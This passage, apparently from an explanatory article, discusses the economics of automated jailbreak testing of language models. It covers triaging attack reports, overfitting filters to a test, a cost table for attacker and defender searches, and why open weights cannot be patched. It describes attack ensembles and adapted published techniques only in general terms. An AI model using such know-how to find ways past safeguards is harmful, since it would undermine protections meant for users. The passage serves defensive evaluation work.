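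Cheaper attacks make such a system more urgent. If 100 outside groups each found ten jailbreaks a month, developers would receive 1,000 reports a month, many of them variants of the same weakness. Somebody would have to group them, decide which were dangerous and check that the fixes worked.

### Training to the test

If a standard test is cheap, developers can also afford to practise on it, changing a filter and rerunning the test until the model passes. Providers already patch widely shared prompts, so Timm and colleagues adapted published techniques instead of copying the exact wording.

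Repeated testing can improve a score even if the safeguards don't improve. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a filter on 72 requests, and the true attack success rate against each version is 50%. If the results are independent, the best version will have a measured success rate of about 39% by chance. A tester can correct for this by testing the chosen version on new requests. Scale Labs keeps some of its prompts private for a similar reason, to keep them out of training data.

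### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers can use the same cheaper methods, but lower computing costs mainly help testers, who attack thousands of requests. Running the whole six-attack ensemble on one request to a small model costs only about $1 in computing, so an attacker with a single harmful goal gains little from reducing that further. Methods that need fewer queries help attackers more, because they lower the risk of detection.

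Developers of closed models also have better access to their models than attackers do, including to the weights, and can search for attacks before release. After release, they can look for attacks in their logs. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers also monitor a model's hidden reasoning and internal states, which attackers can't see. Fixing a weakness protects every user of the service.

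Whether these advantages are enough depends on how quickly developers can fix what they find. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses, each search finds one of them at random, and a developer with $10,000 searches first. The table shows how much an attacker would then spend, on average, to find an unfixed weakness.

| | Search costs $100 | Search costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer fixes everything it finds | $270 | $2,000 |
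| Developer can fix only 50 weaknesses | $200 | $40 |

Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses, each search finds one of them at random, and the developer spends $10,000 on searches and fixes every weakness it finds. At $100 per search, the developer can afford 100 searches and finds about 63 different weaknesses, leaving 37. An attacker then needs an average of 2.7 searches to find one of those, which costs about $270. At $20 per search, the developer can afford 500 searches and leaves about one weakness, which takes an attacker about 100 searches to find and costs about $2,000. The lower search price therefore makes the attack about seven times as expensive. But if the developer has time to fix only 50 weaknesses, the attacker needs about two searches at either price, so the attack costs a fifth as much at $20 per search as at $100.

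Real weaknesses aren't equally obvious, and updates add new ones. A creative attacker may also look where the developer's tools never search. Davies says attackers and defenders evolve together, with attacks becoming more sophisticated as defences improve. Still, he found that the time experts needed for some jailbreaks rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, which suggests that developers who invest in safeguards can stay ahead of many attackers. For closed models, cheaper attacks will therefore probably help defenders more than attackers, as long as developers also spend more on checking reports and fixing weaknesses.

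Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't patch their copies, and attackers can search those copies for weaknesses, unmonitored, for as long as they like. So cheaper attacks help the developer only before release, when it is still possible to improve the safeguards or decide not to publish the weights.
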